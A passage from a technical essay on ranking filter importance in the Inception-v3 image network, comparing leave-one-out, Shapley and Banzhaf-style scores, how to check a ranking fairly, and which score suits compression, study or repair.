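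One batch of 128 images is too few, though. Suppose removing a filter changes whether the network is right on 2% of images, sometimes correcting an error and sometimes causing one. The measured drop in accuracy then has a standard error of 1.25 percentage points on one batch, but only 0.09 on all 25,000 scoring images. Using all the images would make it easy to identify a filter whose removal lowers accuracy by 3.6 points, the average for the ten filters with the highest Shapley values. It still would not put typical filters in order, because removing a random filter lowers accuracy by only about 0.04 points.

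Dividing 4.5 million batches equally gives each filter about 260 batches, or 33,000 images. The scoring set contains fewer images than that, so leave-one-out could test every filter on the whole set and finish in about 16 hours. Because of truncation, the Shapley run also made only about 260 real measurements per filter. With equal budgets, the main difference would be which other filters were missing during each measurement. If removing filters in Shapley order still did clearly more damage, interactions between filters would be the likely reason.

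Extra computation does not help leave-one-out measure the recall of a single class when there are only 25 scoring images. It would need more images of that class, and ImageNet's training set has over a thousand for most classes. But the network has already learned from those images, so a filter may seem less necessary on them than on new ones.

### Recomputing leave-one-out after each removal

The simplest extension of leave-one-out is to remove one filter, rescore the others, and repeat. On the invented six-filter network, this gives the following accuracies in percent.

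| | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 66 | 50 | 50 | 10 or 50 |
| Lowest possible | 66 | 50 | 26 | 10 |
| Lowest score first | 90 | 90 | 74 | 50 |
| Highest possible | 90 | 90 | 74 | 66 |

When the highest-scoring filters are removed first, recomputing the scores after each removal corrects the error with the complementary pair. Once E is gone, F scores zero, so C is removed next. But the redundant filters A and B also score zero, and they keep that score until a tie-break happens to remove one of them. Redundancy isn't a problem when the lowest-scoring filters are removed first, because one of A and B is removed early with a score of zero and the other's score then jumps to 40, which protects it. Recomputed leave-one-out is therefore better suited to compression than to finding important filters. Deleting half of a layer of 512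 filters this way takes about 98,000 measurements.

In *TopoSHAP*, Papillon and Miolane (2026) use the method to simplify topological neural networks, which process data such as molecules and can represent rings as well as atoms and bonds. Their networks have 11 modules, each handling one kind of relation between these parts. Removing the least useful module at each step takes 66 measurements, while computing exact Shapley values takes 2,048. They consider it unsound to choose modules by Shapley value when two modules can do the same job, so they never do so.

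They also compared the two approaches on single predictions, using four sets of molecules in which the part that determines the answer is known. One approach kept the parts with the highest Shapley values, and the other kept the parts that survived step-by-step elimination. The figures are Jaccard overlaps with the known part, so higher is better.

| | Benzene | Fluoride-carbonyl | Mutagenicity | Alkane-carbonyl |
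|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Elimination | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The Shapley value did better on three of the four but took six to ten times as long. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two methods, but its results are for atoms and may not hold for filters. A model can also get the right answer without relying on the part a chemist would point to.

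### Removing pairs and small groups

Only removing two filters together shows directly that they can replace each other. Inception-v3 has 148 million pairs of filters, so running one batch per pair would take 33 times as much computation as the Shapley run. Testing pairs from a shortlist is practical. Two hundred filters form 19,900 pairs, and testing each pair on all 25,000 scoring images takes about 3.9 million batches.

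Filters that rank much higher by Shapley value than by leave-one-out are good candidates for the shortlist. *ModelLens* (2026), a method for predicting which machine-learning model suits a task, uses this comparison on its own inputs. A model's name and its written description each contributed a lot when the other was absent but little when it was present. Shapley values showed this overlap, which leave-one-out obscured. For filters, the comparison misses redundant pairs in a network that collapses early, because their Shapley values are low too. Testing pairs also misses larger groups of filters that can substitute for one another.

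Adamczewski and colleagues compute a "partial" Shapley value by averaging only over networks with a few filters removed. They suggest also including networks with only a few filters left, since there are equally many of those. That may be informative within one layer, but it would not help for the whole of Inception-v3, which performs at chance long before so few filters are left.

### Averaging over lightly damaged networks

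Another option is to keep the random sampling but damage the network less. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) describes a family of scores that includes both the Shapley value and leave-one-out. The paper applies these scores to training examples, but they also work for filters.

1. Draw a number t between 0 and 1, with a density of β × t^(β-1).
2. Keep each of the other filters with probability t and remove the rest.
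3. Measure V with and without the filter in question, and record the difference.
4. Repeat and average.

With β = 1, every t is equally likely and the average is the Shapley value. As β grows, t approaches 1 and the score approaches leave-one-out. *FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) recommends trying a list of values for β, the largest of which is 16. With β = 16, the network lacks 6% of its other filters on average, and about four-fifths of the samples lack less than 10%. These scores keep all of the Shapley value's four properties except efficiency.

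Kwon and Zou recommend the opposite for training examples, giving more weight to small sets because they are more informative. One more example hardly changes a model trained on many others, so its effect is hard to distinguish from noise. In Inception-v3, small sets are uninformative because the network doesn't work with so few filters. The ordinary Shapley value therefore already depends mostly on lightly damaged networks, and a larger β should change the ranking less than the formula suggests.

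Fixing t gives the weighted Banzhaf value, as *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) explains. The ordinary Banzhaf value uses t = 0.5. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) cites work showing that this value can be more robust to noise in the measurements than the Shapley value. On Inception-v3, however, computing it would mean removing about half the filters every time, and nearly all of them would score zero. A t of 0.95 or higher would be more sensible.

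Even then, redundancy is hard to detect. Suppose two filters are perfect substitutes and together worth 2 points. With t = 0.95, one is missing in 5% of the samples in which the other is measured, so each scores 0.1 points. If a removal changes the result on 2% of images, 260 batches leave a standard error of about 0.08 points, which makes the pair hard to distinguish from filters that do nothing. Testing the pair directly would be far more reliable.

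### Checking a ranking

A fair comparison uses separate images for scoring and testing, because the top of a long list always contains some filters that scored high by chance. If all 17,216 filters had no effect and the standard error was 0.09 points, the highest leave-one-out score would still be about 0.36 points. When chance has inflated the top scores, the removal curve falls faster on the scoring images than on new ones.

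The test should also use the same replacement value for every method and insert it at the same point in the layer. If a score's lead disappears when the test switches from the mean to zero, the score led because it used the same replacement value as the test. Published descriptions of which value a method uses are not always reliable. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists Neuron Shapley as using zero, although Ghorbani and Zou describe replacement with the mean.

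If the comparison excludes some filters, it should exclude them from every ranking. If only the Shapley list left out the filters that all classes need, removing the filters on the other lists would reduce overall accuracy, and the Shapley ranking would look more class-specific because of the exclusion.

The random controls should include sets that take the same number of filters from each layer as the ranking's top set does. If 15 of a ranking's top 20 filters come from the first few layers, and removing 15 random filters from those layers does nearly as much harm as removing the ranked 15, the ranking identifies important layers but not important filters within them. It would still look excellent if it were compared only with random draws from the whole network.

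*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares large weights with a random control, using individual weights rather than filters. Some ways of altering the largest 10% of weights reduced accuracy by 45% to 80%, compared with 3% to 7% for the same number of random weights. Yet about a third of the large weights had minimal impact, so the group result is weak evidence about any single weight.

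The whole procedure needs repeating with different random orders, different samples of images and, if possible, separately trained networks. In a single run, one of two nearly equal methods can come out ahead by chance. If the top method changes between runs, the results don't show that any one method is best.

The results should include the entire removal curve in both directions, because two papers that each report a single point could reach opposite conclusions, as in the six-filter example. Someone who wants to study ten filters should look at the first ten removals rather than the area under the whole curve.

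A comparison should report how many filters the top-k lists share. Two unrelated lists of k filters out of n share k²/n on average, which is about 0.1 for the top 40 of 13,770. If the two top-40 lists shared 35, someone could examine the ten filters that appear in only one list. If the lists share almost no filters but removing either set does equal damage, the network depends on many different sets of filters.

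Chen and colleagues report that at most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by the effect of removing each one alone. Chance would give 10%, so size is informative, but ranking by it misses at least about three-quarters of the weights whose removal has the largest effect. Ties may account for some of the disagreement.

### Objections to Shapley rankings

The Shapley value partly measures how a network behaves in conditions it was never trained for, because removing many filters creates combinations of signals that no training image produced. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection about a model's inputs. If a model's third input is always the product of the first two, replacing it alone creates impossible cases, such as 2, 3 and 10.

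This objection matters little for compression and repair, because the engineer will run the damaged network anyway. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know what a filter does in the intact network. Leave-one-out disturbs the network least, Shapley values disturb it most, and an average over lightly damaged networks falls in between. Computing the score with 1% and then 5% of the filters missing would show how much the ranking depends on the damage.

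Kumar and colleagues also question averaging marginal contributions over every possible set of features. Each contribution shows what a feature adds to one particular set, but they doubt that the average can be used to answer any question a person would ask. Their example is a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, which is necessary, rather than by one of the mutations, neither of which is necessary.

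The example is a smaller problem for ranking than for dividing credit, because Shapley values and leave-one-out both put the temperature first. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. If the beetle has both mutations, leave-one-out gives 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation. Whether the mutations should get any credit depends on whether the question is about this beetle or about what makes wings grow.

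Other results do concern the order. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, show that the Shapley value can rank the less influential of two inputs first even in a linear model, and that this happens more often when the inputs are strongly correlated. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases where an input irrelevant to a prediction scores higher than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the cause is averaging over sets of inputs that should not count. Anyone ranking filters has to decide whether heavily damaged networks should count. If nobody will ever run a network with half its filters missing, there is little reason to let such networks influence the order.

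A filter's Shapley value can also change when neither the filter nor the network's answers have changed. Suppose filter A adds 30 points alone but only 6 when B is present. Its Shapley value is (30 + 6)/2 = 18. If B is then given a perfect substitute, A comes before both of them in only a third of all orders, so its value falls to 30/3 + 6 × 2/3 = 14. Its leave-one-out score is 6 in both cases. This effect follows from an argument by Kumar and colleagues about duplicate inputs. A single ranking for the whole network can therefore favour a filter merely because the filters it overlaps with have few copies.

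The last objection is that cumulative removal tests group removals, so it favors scores computed from group removals. Papillon and Miolane ran a test of this type on four datasets, removing parts of the input from the top of each ranking and averaging the probability of the model's original answer. The Shapley ranking had the lowest average on all four. On a protein dataset, for example, it averaged 0.34, compared with 0.43 for the ranking from single removals. This is an advantage if the aim is to remove groups, but it is not independent evidence that the highest-ranked parts are the most worth studying.

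A network whose filters are of known importance would be a more independent test. For example, one could replace an important filter with two copies, halve the outgoing weights of each, and see how far the copies fall in each ranking. This would not change the network's output, so any fall would be due to the score.

### Reliance and need

A Shapley value computed by masking, or removing, parts of a network describes a network that has already been trained. Papillon and Miolane tested whether it also predicts which parts a newly trained network would need. They trained a separate network for each of the 64 possible subsets of six of the modules, in 12 combinations of data and settings with three random seeds each. They then computed Shapley values from these networks, each of which had learned to work with the modules it had. They compared these values with Shapley values from masking modules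 in a single network trained for only five epochs.

The pooled rank correlation was 0.23, with a 95% interval from -0.05 to 0.52. It rose to 0.32 when the masked networks were scored by accuracy instead of by their raw outputs. In individual settings it ranged from -0.37 to 0.94, but this spread is hard to interpret because the correlation between two unrelated orders of six items has a standard deviation of 0.45. The correlation also varied with the seed, and in one setting its standard deviation across the three seeds was 0.95.

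The masked networks had little training and were scored on validation data, while the retrained ones were fully trained and scored on test data with a different measure. These differences could partly explain the weak agreement between masking and retraining. The comparison also used modules, which are much larger than filters. Still, weak agreement is what one would expect if networks often learn to rely on one of several equally good options, because masking that option does harm, but a network trained without it would use another.

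Chen and colleagues found a similar gap for individual weights. Removing the largest 10% and retraining left accuracy 10% to 20% below the original, but nearly all the damage that retraining did not repair came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. An engineer who plans to retrain should therefore compare rankings after retraining, when the gap between them is usually smaller.

### Which score for which purpose

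No study has compared all these methods on the same network. The recommendations for recomputed leave-one-out and for pairs are based mainly on how the methods work.

| Purpose | Computation available | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Compress, then retrain on plenty of data | Almost none | Weight norm, within each layer |
| Compress without retraining | A few random orders per layer | Shapley value, within each layer |
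| Compress without retraining, with many substitutes | About 100,000 measurements for a layer of 512 | Leave-one-out, recomputed after each deletion |
| Delete a single filter | One measurement per filter | Leave-one-out |
| Choose filters to study | All scoring images for each filter | Leave-one-out with a loss as V |
| Find a small set that the network depends on | Millions of batches | Shapley value, checked against recomputed leave-one-out |
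| Repair an unwanted behaviour | One measurement per filter for each removal | Recomputed leave-one-out, with the behaviour as V |
| Find filters that replace each other | Millions of batches | Removal of pairs from a shortlist |
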